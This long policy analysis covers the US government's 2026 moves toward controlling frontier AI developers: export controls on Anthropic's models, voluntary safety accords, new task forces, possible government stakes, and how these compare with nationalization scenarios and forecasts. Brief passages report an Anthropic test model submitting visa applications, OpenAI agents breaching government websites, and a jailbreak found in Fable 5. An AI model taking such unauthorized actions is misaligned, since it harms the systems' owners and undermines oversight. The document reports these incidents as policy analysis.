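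Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it a considerable stretch to treat that exchange as a release of the model. Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules, and in 2016 it said that potential access to technology alone isn't a release. Its rules for deemed exports also exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes recover the source code from it.

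The government's best reply is that customers can copy some of a model's abilities without seeing its weights, by training their own model on its answers to a huge number of questions. This is called distillation, and Anthropic itself has often complained that Chinese developers do it. But if slow and incomplete copying were enough, Commerce would have had the same reason to include object code.

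Rozenshtein also suggests that an answer that helps build a cyberweapon might count as technology under export law, which defines the term to include information needed to develop or use a controlled product. That argument would support controlling dangerous answers, but the letter targeted the whole of both models. The letter also relied on a rule about military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia, but applied to foreigners from everywhere.

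Rozenshtein considers the legal framework plausible, while the Harvard Law Review considers it novel and uncertain, which seems closer to the text of the rules. In January, the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many of its members thought existing law didn't cover it. Legion Legaltech, a legal technology company, sued over the letter on June 23, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never rule on their legality.

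Even a narrow order covering only the weights would lock out employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents, perhaps including the people best able to repair the safeguards. A developer could prepare by making sure some of the people who know each safeguard well would still be allowed to work on it.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued days before the letter that the government should be able to block a model if an outside assessment found unacceptable risks. He also wanted protection against favoritism and arbitrary decisions. Commerce showed it could stop a release within hours, but no outside assessor had to agree, and the letter set no standard for making the model available again. Rozenshtein thinks Congress should require an outside assessment and set such a standard if the government wants to keep this power.

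### The request to delay GPT-5.6

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that officials also asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. The authority and evidence behind this request, and how it ended, are much less clear than in Anthropic's case. Limiting a model to vetted partners resembles a stage in the June order, but developers volunteer for that stage, and the order doesn't empower officials to require it.

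According to Sacks, Commerce restricted Fable 5 because Anthropic had turned down a request, so a developer that receives one now has a strong reason to comply. Safety teams can learn little from an informal delay, because they may never find out which test result alarmed the government.

### Promises without legal force

On September 29, Trump and leading AI companies signed a White House accord under which the companies would supervise themselves with help from outside auditors. Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty.

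The two sides met again on December 3 to set dates. CNA (2026) names SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic as the companies at the meeting, and reports these milestones from a White House statement:

| Deadline | What the companies should have done | How the White House describes the promise |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety | They "agreed" |
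| December 31, 2026 | Announce how they will introduce controls on their models' alignment in critical areas, including unexpected access to computer systems | They "agreed" |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | They "committed" |
| January 31, 2027 | Have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | They "will aim to" |

The wording on the board committee is the weakest, although directors are the only people in the table who could overrule a chief executive. A committee that met on January 31 would also have little to review, because the internal standards are due the same day.

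The first deadline left the companies four weeks to hire an auditor. Financial auditors work from detailed accounting rules, but nobody has comparable rules for deciding whether a model is safe. One auditor could spend months trying to make a model misbehave while another just checks that the company has a written policy, and both companies could claim to have met the deadline. Each company also hires its own auditor, so it has some freedom to choose an undemanding one.

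The milestones don't settle who will read the auditor's findings or what happens if they are bad, and whether the work affects a release depends on both. An alignment researcher at one of the six companies could usefully ask now whether the auditor will see failed tests, and whether the board committee will hear about them before the model goes on sale.

Amazon and Microsoft are not among the six, although both run large cloud businesses and Amazon's warning started the Fable 5 affair. An accord among developers can therefore fail to cover cloud companies whose computers run the models.

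The promises could still gain some legal force. Lying to federal officials is a crime, and a company that misleads investors about its safety controls may break securities law. An agency could also write the milestones into a contract. A company that stays in the accord therefore has reason to describe its controls accurately, though none of this would force a company to sign or stay.

### The Super Intelligence Force

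On October 4, Trump announced a group to oversee this policy, as reported in CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the group, and its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, Scott Kupor and Emil Michael. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run its working group on the accord.

The Force adopted its charter on October 15, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). It then has 120 days, until February 12, 2027, to work out how the government should handle advanced AI. It also asked the president's science advisers for a report on three kinds of risk: cyberattacks and threats to critical infrastructure; biological and other dual-use dangers; and "model control and accountability". The third category brings back some of the safety questions that the June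 order left out.

*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the first meeting covered no new laws or rules. But the leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate late reports of incidents or a failure to correct them. Their first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the March memo against Anthropic, will build the system through which developers report breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. A company in a dispute with his department would have to send him the best evidence against its own product. It might do so if it expected the problem to become public anyway, but it would have little reason to report a near miss that nobody else had noticed.

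Aviation has a partial solution to this problem. American pilots can report their mistakes to NASA, which removes their names, rather than to the regulator that could suspend their licenses. AI developers are harder to anonymize because there are so few of them, but the government could promise not to use a promptly filed report as grounds for canceling a contract. Such a promise would probably produce more useful warnings than a threat of cancellation.

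The threat also lacks a clear legal basis. When *TIME* asked Trump about reports that OpenAI's agents had breached government websites, he said that companies could face penalties that are "not going to be acceptable to them". The main federal law against hacking punishes people who gain access intentionally, so prosecutors could struggle to apply it to a developer whose agent broke into a website without being told to.

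### The Justice Department's task force

The Justice Department set up its own Super Intelligence Task Force in a memo of October 13 and announced it on November 5. National Law Review lists its six jobs:

- organize the department's criminal and civil cases that involve advanced AI;
- prevent its offices from getting in each other's way;
- recommend which cases to give priority;
- deal with the Super Intelligence Force and other agencies;
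- take over the work of an earlier AI task force and coordinate the lawsuits that the department brings;
- write guidance on prosecutions and on how to judge a company's compliance measures, and advise on new laws.

This group has more power than the Super Intelligence Force because its members can use existing criminal law, subpoenas and lawsuits. The memo doesn't add to those powers. Local prosecutors may have to notify the task force before they open an AI case or file charges, but they don't appear to need its approval. Notifying it could slow them down and give companies' lawyers another office to appeal to.

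The memo is mainly about protecting American AI from foreign governments and criminals. It also covers companies that commit fraud or break other laws, so an AI developer could be a suspect as well as a victim.

The compliance guidance could matter most for safety teams. Prosecutors often treat a company more leniently if it had serious controls in place before something went wrong. If the department counted an external auditor and a board committee as evidence of serious controls, companies would have a legal reason to keep the accord's voluntary promises. Good records of safety tests would then be useful to a company's lawyers as well as its engineers.

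### Which stakes are real

The administration's shareholdings in chip companies are real, but its stakes in AI developers are still only talk.

| Company | What has happened | What people have only suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | The government took about 10 percent | None |
| GlobalFoundries, a chipmaker | The company announced an agreement for about 2 percent | None |
| Nvidia, the leading AI chip designer | The government takes a cut of some chip sales | A stake, which Trump has reportedly considered |
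| OpenAI | No stake | 5 percent, reportedly offered by the company |
| Anthropic | No stake | Trump said he "might" take one |

The Intel deal shows how a government can get shares without passing a law or seizing anything. In August 2025, Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his past ties to China. Days later, Trump announced that Tan had agreed to his suggestion that the government take a 10 percent stake in Intel, in return for up to $8.9 billion from the Commerce Department. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute told CBS News that the administration had built its whole portfolio of shares without approval from Congress. By contrast, Congress authorized the government's investments in banks during the 2008 financial crisis.

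In an interview with *TIME* on September 28, Trump ruled out nationalizing the leading AI developers, according to *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026). Asked why he hadn't taken shares in them as he had with Intel, he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that." He said the Intel stake had made the government about "$60 billion".

According to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, Altman had already suggested a version of this, in which each leading AI company would give 5 percent of its shares to American sovereign funds, which are state-owned investment funds. A small stake might make the public more tolerant of AI and help protect AI companies' owners against a larger takeover, though Altman's motives can only be guessed at. Anthropic and the administration both denied discussing a stake in Anthropic.

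The White House answered questions about Nvidia in late 2026 by pointing to a November 23 interview. In it, Trump said he would have "loved" to take a stake in the company but worried about legal problems, including accusations of insider trading.

The reported list of "national champions" that includes Anthropic also hasn't changed who owns any company. A government can favor a company with contracts, permits or access to electricity without owning shares in it, and being on a list doesn't by itself give a company any of those benefits.

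Congress has gone no further, though a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence. The Cairo Review interprets this wording as an early sign of contingency planning.

Intel is an imperfect model for AI developers because it received federal money in return for its shares. If OpenAI or Anthropic can raise enough from private investors, the government has less to offer them. It could offer faster reviews, contracts or help with power plants instead, but then the shares would be part of what a company gives in exchange for a government decision.

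### When the regulator owns shares

A regulator that owns shares in a company loses money when it restricts that company's products. As a hypothetical example, suppose the government holds a 5 percent stake, worth $50 billion, in a developer worth $1 trillion. Its testers find a dangerous flaw in the newest model and recommend a three-month ban. If the ban would cut the company's value by 8 percent, the government would lose $4 billion on its shares. That would give it a financial reason to keep the model on sale despite the flaw.

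The shares could also make the government too strict with other companies. If it held no shares in a rival developer, banning the rival's model might send customers to the company it had invested in and raise the value of its stake. The Fable 5 case would have looked much worse if the Commerce Department had held shares in OpenAI at the time, even if the officials had decided honestly.

Altman's version reduces this second problem. A government that owned 5 percent of every leading developer would gain little by favoring one over another. But it would still lose money from a rule that slowed all of them, and it would have a reason to protect them from smaller competitors in which it held no shares.

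$4 billion is a small sum in the federal budget, and officials don't get to keep it, so the political incentive may be stronger than the financial one. A president who boasts about the gain on Intel won't want to explain a large loss on OpenAI a month before an election. A shareholder also has one good reason to care about safety, since a catastrophe could make the shares worthless, but selling risky models gradually may look profitable until then.

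Nvidia is already a milder example. The government decides which of the company's chips may go to China and takes a share of the revenue from some chip sales, so it makes money when it licenses chips that are subject to the revenue share. Trump also personally holds tens of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia shares, according to his financial disclosures, and the White House helped reinstate its chief executive, Jensen Huang. A White House spokesman said that outside institutions manage the president's investments independently and denied a conflict of interest.

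Release reviews would make insider trading harder to avoid. Under the June order, officials can learn weeks before investors do that a model is unusually capable, and they may also know that the government plans to ask for a delay. Kalash's idea of a separate fund with limited voting rights would help keep regulators away from the trading, but a president would still know that a harsh decision would reduce the fund's value.

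### After the midterm elections

Democrats won control of Congress in the November elections and would take over in January 2027. DeHaven told CBS News that they would "definitely" look into the government's shareholdings. Some Democrats had already asked for documents about stakes in three mining companies, because they worried that ownership could influence permits and other decisions.

Committees in the new Congress can hold hearings and demand documents, so they could find out more about the request to delay GPT-5.6 or the evidence behind the Fable 5 letter. They could also ask the six companies for their auditors' findings. A law requiring tests before release would be much harder to pass, because Trump opposes AI regulation and Congress needs two-thirds of both houses to override a veto. Democrats might get a narrower rule into a bill that the president wants to sign, such as the annual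 defense bill.

The Super Intelligence Force is due to finish its 120 days about six weeks after the new Congress meets. If it recommends a permanent system of release reviews, the administration will have to decide whether to ask a Democratic Congress for clear legal authority or continue with requests and export letters.

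## How the scenarios compare with events, and what scenario work is worth

By early December 2026, the US government had labeled Anthropic a security risk, issued an order that took two of its models offline, and collected voluntary promises from six companies. It owned no shares in a frontier developer. None of the main scenario sets describes that combination, but some come much closer than others.

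| Scenario set | Method | Expected form of control | Trigger | Timing | Who decides | Use for safety work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Forecast from trends and history | Single national project, perhaps a joint venture | Frightening AI incident or discovery of spies | Under way between late 2026 and 2028 | Government chain of command | Security and safety rules inside a project |
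| Cheng and Katzke | List of levers and three short scenarios | Many levers, private ownership | Loss of researchers, drone swarms, lethal virus designs | Scenarios in 2027, 2029 and 2035 | Agencies and companies, in varying shares | Fitting safety work to likely levers |
| Barnett and Scher | Four scenarios and the moves between them | Halt, national project, light touch or standoff | AI emergency, new capability or threat from a rival | No dates | Depends on the scenario | About 400 research questions |
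| AI 2027 | Dated narrative with two endings | Contract, then joint committee, then merger | Stolen weights and a whistleblower's leak | 2027 | Executives and officials together | Agreeing early on evidence that stops a model |
| Intelligence Rising | Repeated game with rules | Partnership in the US, nationalization in China | Rapid AI progress | Late in the game | Usually the company in the US | Early legal preparation and verification |
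| RAND's "Day After" games | Two-turn crisis game | Emergency measures or support for companies | Rogue AI agents, a Chinese AGI program, a pandemic | 12 to 18 months ahead | President, on officials' advice | Finding gaps in preparation |
| Ottawa workshop | Five scenarios from three variables | Not specified | Not specified | 2030 | Not specified | Groundwork for international agreements |

Events can refute Aschenbrenner, who gives dates, but they can only show that Barnett and Scher's undated set left out something important.

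### Many levers, but few steps

Cheng and Katzke come closest to describing the form that government control has taken. The Pentagon used procurement law, the Commerce Department used export controls, and the White House invited developers to share their models before release. In their terms, these are levers on oversight, customers and uses. The companies stayed private and kept their own managers.

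Cheng and Katzke's idea that control grows step by step matched events less well. The June order on early access was voluntary, but ten days later Commerce told Anthropic to cut off every foreign user of two models. Officials skipped the mildest measure on customers that Cheng and Katzke describe, a duty to disclose the major ones. Commerce then lifted its restrictions within three weeks, so control did not keep growing. The Cairo Review expects this pattern to continue, with each crisis giving agencies a reason to seek new powers before Congress has written any rules.

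In *AI 2027*, the government extends its control by changing a Pentagon contract. This detail could easily have been wrong, but the real Pentagon tried to do much the same. The fictional company agrees to the new terms. In reality, OpenAI quickly reached an agreement, but Anthropic refused and sued.

Barnett and Scher thought in 2025 that the government's light-touch approach wouldn't last, and the government has since moved away from it, though not to a national project. Their agenda's main weakness as a guide to 2026 is therefore that it has no separate scenario for partial control.

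Aschenbrenner's forecast of a single project could still come true, since its dates run to 2028, but two facts count against it. In September, Trump ruled out nationalizing the leading developers, though a president can change his mind. And the Pentagon could dismiss Anthropic's objections partly because it had other suppliers, an advantage it would lose if the developers merged.

The games have a mixed record. In Intelligence Rising, American companies usually kept the final decision on deployment, but Anthropic lost it for more than two weeks in June. Governments in the game mostly acted late, but the Commerce Department acted three days after Fable 5's release, on the evidence of a demonstration rather than a disaster. Players rarely used the Defense Production Act, and real officials threatened to use it but apparently dropped the idea.

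### Triggers nobody had written down

Mythos is the closest real case to a trigger imagined in the scenarios. In several of them, the government steps in when a model becomes dangerously capable, and the White House responded to Mythos's ability to find software flaws. It did so without a theft or disaster to prompt it, because Anthropic itself announced the danger and held the model back.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began over the wording of a contract, a trigger that appears in none of the sets in the table. Officials in the scenarios want more security, faster progress or more military work, whereas in February 2026 US officials punished Anthropic for keeping two safety limits. Cheng and Katzke's drone scenario is the closest. In it, the government compels AI companies to do military work, but because of a Chinese breakthrough.

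Defense Secretary Hegseth's ban on business between military contractors and Anthropic also threatened the company in a way the scenarios don't consider. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* points out that Anthropic runs its models largely in data centers owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and that at least Amazon and Microsoft have military contracts. If those two had obeyed the ban literally, Anthropic could no longer have competed at the frontier. A government could therefore destroy an AI developer without taking anything from it, by making its suppliers choose between the developer and their military contracts.

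Courts also mattered more than in the scenarios. There, a determined government either overcomes lawsuits or avoids them, but in reality two courts reached opposite results on Anthropic's designations. The Fable 5 affair began with a warning from Amazon, and no scenario gives a cloud provider that role.

Trump's interest in shares is financial. He talks about the government's profit on Intel, whereas officials in the scenarios take control for national security. Schneier and Sanders also start from finances when they propose nationalizing companies that investors have abandoned, but they published that proposal in August 2026, after much of the year's evidence had appeared.

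### How much credit each set deserves

Cheng and Katzke were right, but their model allows almost any combination of government levers, so it was unlikely to be wrong. *AI 2027* described a contract, a more specific claim that could more easily have been wrong. It deserves more credit for getting that detail right, though a single success could be luck.

It is also too early for events to distinguish strongly between some scenarios. Suppose an observer at the start of 2026 thought two paths equally likely: levers alone until the end of 2028, or a single project by then. During 2026 the government used levers, and there was no merger. If that had a 90 percent chance on the path with levers alone, and a 70 percent chance on the path to a project (which would probably begin with levers too), the observer should now put the first path at 56 percent, up from 50, which is a small change for such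 an eventful year. If there is still no merger at the end of 2028, the forecast of a project will have failed.

Hindsight makes the match between scenarios and events look clearer than it is. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has studied political forecasting for decades, recommends imagining how the past could have gone differently. In remarks published by Edge, he says this can remind people of what they didn't know at the time. If Anthropic had accepted the Pentagon's terms in February, the year's events would have looked much more like the quiet contract changes in *AI 2027*. If Amazon's researchers hadn't found a jailbreak, Commerce might never have sent its letter, and the early-access scheme would look like a gentle first step under Cheng and Katzke's model.

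### How Beijing directs companies it doesn't own

None of the scenario sets covers China in much detail. Aschenbrenner mostly describes China stealing technology and racing to build AI, and Cheng and Katzke model only the American government. In Intelligence Rising, the players, who were mostly Western, found it fairly easy to nationalize Tencent. *AI 2027* has China's leader begin to nationalize AI research in mid-2026, which is one of the few political predictions in any set whose date has already arrived.

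The Cairo Review, writing in June 2026, describes something different. It calls the belief that Beijing could simply nationalize its leading AI companies overnight partly true and mostly misleading. The Chinese state has far more power over private companies than the American government does, and for that reason it has less need to own them. The article calls this arrangement "state steering". It works through several channels:

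- Filing rules. Companies have to file or register their models with regulators, who also control cybersecurity reviews and the use of data. Officials can hold up a product without owning any of the company.
- Computing resources. The state builds large computing platforms and influences who may use them. The agency that supervises the biggest state-owned companies has pushed them to invest in computing power, and the current five-year plan covers leasing it and dispatching it nationally. A private developer that is short of chips has a strong reason to follow official priorities.
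- Procurement. Government bodies and state-owned companies are large customers, so they can reward developers who meet their standards and join national projects.
- Party channels. The Communist Party can give guidance to managers directly, often without a formal order that outsiders could read.

In a hypothetical example, a company in Shanghai wants to train a larger model but can't buy enough chips. A state computing center offers it capacity, and the company joins a government-backed group that develops factory robots. It files the finished model with the regulator and sells it to a state-owned carmaker. Officials have influenced what the company builds, when it releases the model and who buys it, though the founders still own all their shares.

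Beijing also has reasons to avoid a takeover. China's AI companies depend on young engineers who could leave, on open research and on intense competition among several cities. A company that answered to a ministry might lose its best people and fall behind, even with plenty of state computing power. Chinese officials seem to know this, since they have promised in policy documents to improve pay and make it easier to move between companies and research institutes. A 2025 law reaffirmed the place of private business in the economy.

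The article names five conditions under which Beijing would consider harder measures:

1. One company becomes indispensable and resists the state's guidance, especially on military or security matters.
2. A model contributes to a serious incident, such as a major cyberattack, help with a biological weapon, or social unrest.
3. War or an acute crisis breaks out, for example over Taiwan, or sanctions threaten China's access to chips.
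4. An American or allied company crosses a dangerous capability threshold while China depends on private companies whose interests differ from the state's.
5. Leading companies use foreign data centers or foreign money in ways that Beijing finds unacceptable.

Even then, according to the article, officials would begin with stricter licensing, more party involvement, compulsory access to models and direct instructions, and would seize a company only if these failed. The fourth condition, which the article describes as perhaps the most important, depends largely on what American companies do. Some Chinese officials may already see Mythos as the start of it.

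If this account is right, *AI 2027* was wrong about mid-2026. But the account is a commentary that relies heavily on official documents, which describe how the government wants the system to work. The party could also take much tighter control of a company through its own channels without foreigners noticing. The prediction has probably failed, though the evidence is weaker than it would be for a similar claim about an American company.

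### When each side sees an army behind the other's companies

According to an article in The Cairo Review, the biggest danger is that China and the United States will misread each other. Chinese analysts took the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, and reports that the company's engineers work inside the National Security Agency, as proof that Washington won't let a company's safety commitments stand in the way of national security. American analysts often see China's steering of its AI companies as effectively nationalization. However, the article says there is no evidence that these companies are deeply involved in China's military industry, while the Pentagon and American intelligence agencies already use American models.

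Most steps that alarm either side have more than one explanation. A state might give an AI company computing power to build weapons or to help the country's factories compete. If it would do so about equally often for either reason, the step is poor evidence of a weapons program, but someone who already fears such a program will still tend to see the step as confirmation. This makes an agreement harder to reach because each state holds back only if it believes the other will, as in Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma.

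American executives add to the problem when they compare advanced AI to nuclear weapons. If Beijing assumes that the companies and the government work closely together, it will take these comparisons as American policy. Jensen Huang of Nvidia rejects the nuclear analogy because his company's chips are also used for video games, logistics and medical imaging. He has an interest in selling those chips to China, but he is right about their uses.

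Chris Lehane, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, has suggested an international AI safety body that could include China, modeled on the agency that inspects nuclear facilities. The Cairo Review predicts much more limited results from talks between the US and Chinese governments, which might agree on how to tell each other about incidents and how to keep dangerous AI from terrorists while the AI race continues. Even a limited channel would help if it let one government ask the other about the purpose of a new computing center before the generals of the government asking drew their own conclusions.

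### What scenarios do to people's judgment

Scenarios can be useful even if events don't follow them, because planners also use them to think better. Researchers have tested whether scenarios improve people's thinking, though with students, transport planners and political experts rather than people who work on AI policy.

*Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) reports an experiment with 252 graduate management students. Scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to judge the same facts differently when the wording changes. For example, an official with this bias might approve a model described as 95 percent likely to be safe but reject the same model described as 5 percent likely to cause an accident. Scenario planning also improved the quality of decisions more than traditional planning tools did. This second result is weaker because, as *Effect of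 Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) points out, decision quality was self-reported.

Other studies with students found conflicting effects on confidence. In a 1993 experiment, MBA students gave wider ranges for quantities such as profit margins after using scenarios, which means they had become less confident in their estimates. In a 1996 experiment, psychology students became more confident in their 50-year forecasts of things like world population.

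Phadnis and colleagues studied professionals instead, in day-long workshops at a state transportation department, an ocean port and a federal agency. Invited experts judged real investments in roads, railways and ports for the next 30 years. At the department and the port, the experts gave their opinions before seeing any scenario, after a morning with one scenario, and after discussing them all.

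At the port, the experts changed 198 of 285 judgments after seeing several scenarios, but their average confidence stayed about the same (81.1 percent before and 81.4 percent after).

Studying a single scenario shifted experts' opinions toward investments that were useful in it. Of the judgments that changed, 47 percent became more favorable to the investment, but this share was 63 percent for investments that were useful in the scenario the expert had studied and 31 percent for those that were wasteful in it. Experts who had been certain beforehand changed 37 percent of their judgments, compared with 71 percent for the whole group. Someone who reads only *AI 2027* should expect a similar effect, and should probably read a scenario with a different form of control before deciding what to work on.

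At the federal agency, 27 experts chose between funding specific projects and three more flexible strategies. They chose specific projects 65 percent of the time before the workshop and 50 percent of the time afterwards. The shift is encouraging for planners who face several possible futures, but there was no control group, so a day of discussion without scenarios might have had the same effect. The statistical test also treats 351 choices by 27 people as independent, which overstates the strength of the evidence.

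Scenarios may also help people abandon a plan that has stopped working. *Overcoming strategic persistence* describes a business game that players could win only by changing strategy. Players who imagined several futures were better at switching, though the benefit depended on how well they had been doing. A safety team that has spent years advising a company's release committee might need the same help changing its plan if the government takes over release decisions.

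None of these studies shows that scenario users make better decisions in the long run. One study found that companies using scenario planning grew faster and earned more, but successful companies may have more time and money for it.

### How imagining a future makes it seem likely

Tetlock found that scenario exercises can seriously distort experts' probability estimates. He asked political experts to think through many ways Canada might break up and possible futures for Japan's economy. According to Econlib's (2006) review of his book on expert judgment, the experts' probabilities added up to about 100 percent before the exercise, but afterwards the average expert on Canada gave the possible outcomes a total of 158 percent. Each story became more believable as the expert added details, and the experts didn't lower the other probabilities to compensate. They also raised their estimates for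 events that never happened.

Open-minded experts, whom Tetlock calls "foxes", made this mistake more than "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big theory. Foxes are usually better forecasters, but they took every story seriously, while hedgehogs dismissed stories that didn't fit their theory. LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review of the same book, *Expert Political Judgment*, adds that experts inflated their probabilities more than nonspecialists did, and that stories about change had a stronger effect than stories about things staying the same. These findings fit the audience for AI scenarios fairly well, since many of its members know the subject, pride themselves on being open-minded and read mostly about dramatic change.

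Readers can catch part of the error by adding up their probabilities. Suppose a reader finishes several AI scenarios and gives 40 percent to a national project, 50 percent to soft nationalization, 30 percent to a halt and 38 percent to a light touch. If only one of these can be true in 2030, the total cannot exceed 100 percent, but these add up to 158. Dividing each number by 1.58 brings the total to 100 percent and lowers the national project to about 25 percent. This shrinks all four in the same proportion, so the reader still needs to check whether the most vivid scenario has too large a share.

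Forecasters who learn to avoid this error can benefit from scenarios. Mellers, Ungar, Tetlock and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, using a contest on real political events. In the first year, they randomly assigned forecasters to 45 minutes of scenario training, 45 minutes of probability training, or no training. The scenario training taught people to imagine more possibilities, but also to avoid predicting too much change and to keep their probabilities from adding up to more than 100 percent.

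They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors of a forecast and runs from 0 (perfect) to 2. A forecaster who gives an event a 90 percent chance scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't. Among people who worked alone, forecasts made in the first week of a question scored an average of 0.44 without training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training. Over the whole year, scenario training beat no training, and probability training beat both.

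The gains were small and uneven. In teams, forecasts in the last week were slightly worse with scenario training than with none (0.24 against 0.22). Questions stayed open for only 102 days on average, so the result may not hold for forecasts about 2030. Still, this is the only one of these experiments that randomly assigned people and compared their forecasts with what happened, and its results support combining scenarios with some training in probability.

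The people who run an exercise can also influence its results. *There Is No Such Thing As Unbiased Scenario Planning* reports laboratory and field studies in which seeing real but one-sided information about the business world dramatically changed the futures that managers, executives and students then imagined. Participants in AI exercises often start with an expert's briefing or a background paper, so organizers could give different groups different briefings and see whether their recommendations differ.

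### Five likely steps

A long story can also mislead someone whose probabilities are consistent, because the chances of its steps multiply. If five independent steps each have an 80 percent chance of happening, the whole story has about a 33 percent chance.

Steps toward state control are probably not independent, because rapid AI progress would make most of them more likely. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely, and each step has a 95 percent chance if progress is fast and 65 percent if it is slow. Each step still has an 80 percent chance overall, but the probability of all five is about 44 percent, compared with 33 percent if the steps were independent. Critics who multiply the steps of *AI 2027* as if they were independent will therefore underestimate its probability, while readers who don't multiply at all will overestimate it by a larger margin.

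### Current odds of nationalization

In *A Better Crystal Ball*, Scoblic and Tetlock (2021) propose combining scenarios with probabilities, so that a planner has a range of futures and an estimate of how likely each one is. A few such estimates exist for government control of AI.

The most detailed forecast comes from Anderson-Samways and Delaney, in *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*. They brought together six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy, and showed them how often governments had led the development of comparable inventions, such as the computer and the atomic bomb. The participants discussed the evidence and estimated who would build the first AI to reach an advanced level that the report calls AIR-10, assuming this happens in the United States by 2035.

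On average, they gave a 34 percent chance to a project led by the US government, divided like this:

| Form of the project | Probability |
|---|---|
| Consortium led by the government | 14% |
| Single private contractor | 9% |
| Government laboratory | 4% |
| Nationalized company | 4% |
| Private company under legal compulsion | 3% |

Aschenbrenner's joint venture is closest to the consortium, the most likely form on the list. Outright nationalization accounts for only about an eighth of the total. Participants gave a 46 percent chance that the military or intelligence agencies would run the project if the government led it. Forecasters put the chance of a government-led project at 28 percent on average, and policy experts put it at 40 percent. The estimate is rough, with only 11 participants and an average 90 percent confidence interval of 11 to 61 percent, but it covers several forms of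 control, and their probabilities add up to the total.

Forecasting websites collect predictions on simpler questions. In November 2025, 82 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) put the chance of this happening by the end of 2028 at 20 percent. In December 2024, 69 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI* gave a 12 percent chance that the first AGI would come from a nationalized organization. Both figures predate the events of 2026. In June 2026, Octagon AI reported that a prediction market, where people bet money on outcomes, priced government control before 2030 at 40 percent.

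The 20 and 40 percent figures are hard to reconcile. A 20 percent chance over the three years to the end of 2028 is about 7 percent a year. If the market was also right, the chance of a takeover in 2029 alone, given none before, would be 25 percent. The difference more likely comes from the news of 2026, different forecasters or different definitions of control than from something special about 2029, such as a new president.

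Estimates of the odds of nationalization can depend heavily on how the word is defined. Metaculus' *Will any of these AI companies be nationalized before Jan 1st 2030?* showed 75 percent for soft nationalization of at least one frontier company and 40 percent for hard nationalization. Only two people had answered, so the numbers are worthless as forecasts, but they show how much the same people's answers can change with the definition. Anyone who quotes odds of nationalization should say whether the 2026 restrictions on Fable 5 would have counted.

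Market prices can also follow headlines too closely. Prediction Hunt's *OpenAI Government Stake Hits 64% After Trump-Sanders-Altman Convergence* reports that the odds of a government stake in OpenAI rose from 14 to 64 percent within days, mostly because of statements by politicians and the company. By early December, the government still owned no shares in OpenAI.

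## Choosing safety work when the government's role is uncertain

Published estimates of the probability that the US government will take control of an AI company range from about 20 to 40 percent, though they use slightly different dates and definitions. A safety team has to plan next year's work without a better estimate. It can still ask who would use its results under each form of government involvement, and how much of the work would still be useful if it guessed wrong about the government's role.

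Four scenarios are enough to show the differences. Under light oversight, companies decide on releases and the government is mostly a customer. Under release review, companies still build the models, but officials test them and can delay a release. The other two scenarios are a single national project and an international halt.

### Who would use the results

| Work | Light oversight | Release review | National project | International halt |
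|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Developers' training teams | Developers' training teams | The project's researchers | Researchers preparing for the end of the halt |
| Capability evaluations | A company's release committee | Government testers | The project's leaders and safety board | Inspectors who decide which models may keep running |
| Security of weights | Each developer | Developers and the testing agency | The project's security service | Whoever guards the remaining models |
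| Safety cases | Executives and auditors | The reviewing agency | The safety board | The body that decides whether to resume |
| Verification | Almost nobody | Officials checking limits on computing power | Diplomats seeking a way out of a race | Every party to the agreement |
| Law and policy | Legislators and company lawyers | Agencies and courts | Congress and the project's lawyers | Treaty negotiators |

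Alignment research has users in every scenario, but for now they are mostly the developers' own staff. Popa, Jain and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind set out an approach to severe harm from AI that sorts the dangers into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Google DeepMind can act on the technical parts directly because it controls how its models are trained. A national project might exclude some of these staff because they lack security clearances, and a halt might leave them without a new model to study. Methods that researchers can develop on small, public models would be least affected by either change.

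Capability evaluations keep their value only if outsiders can run them. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a federal law under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main body for testing AI models, would evaluate the most capable models before release. According to OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), CAISI would judge a model's safeguards as well as its abilities, so a test that ignores safeguards would cover only half of what CAISI needs to assess. OpenAI also wants CAISI to certify outside assessors, who would regularly check how much AI is speeding up a developer's own research and which models the developer uses internally. An independent testing group could therefore have official work even if the government never hired it.

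Weight security is a safe choice when the government's role is uncertain, because everyone who holds a powerful model wants to prevent its theft. There may be more places to guard, though, if government testers need their own copy of a model, since thieves could then target their laboratory too.

A safety case has to convince different readers in different scenarios. A company's executives may know the model well, while an agency, a board or an international body will know only what they read in the safety case. Engineers lose little by writing for outsiders from the start, even if the executives remain the only readers.

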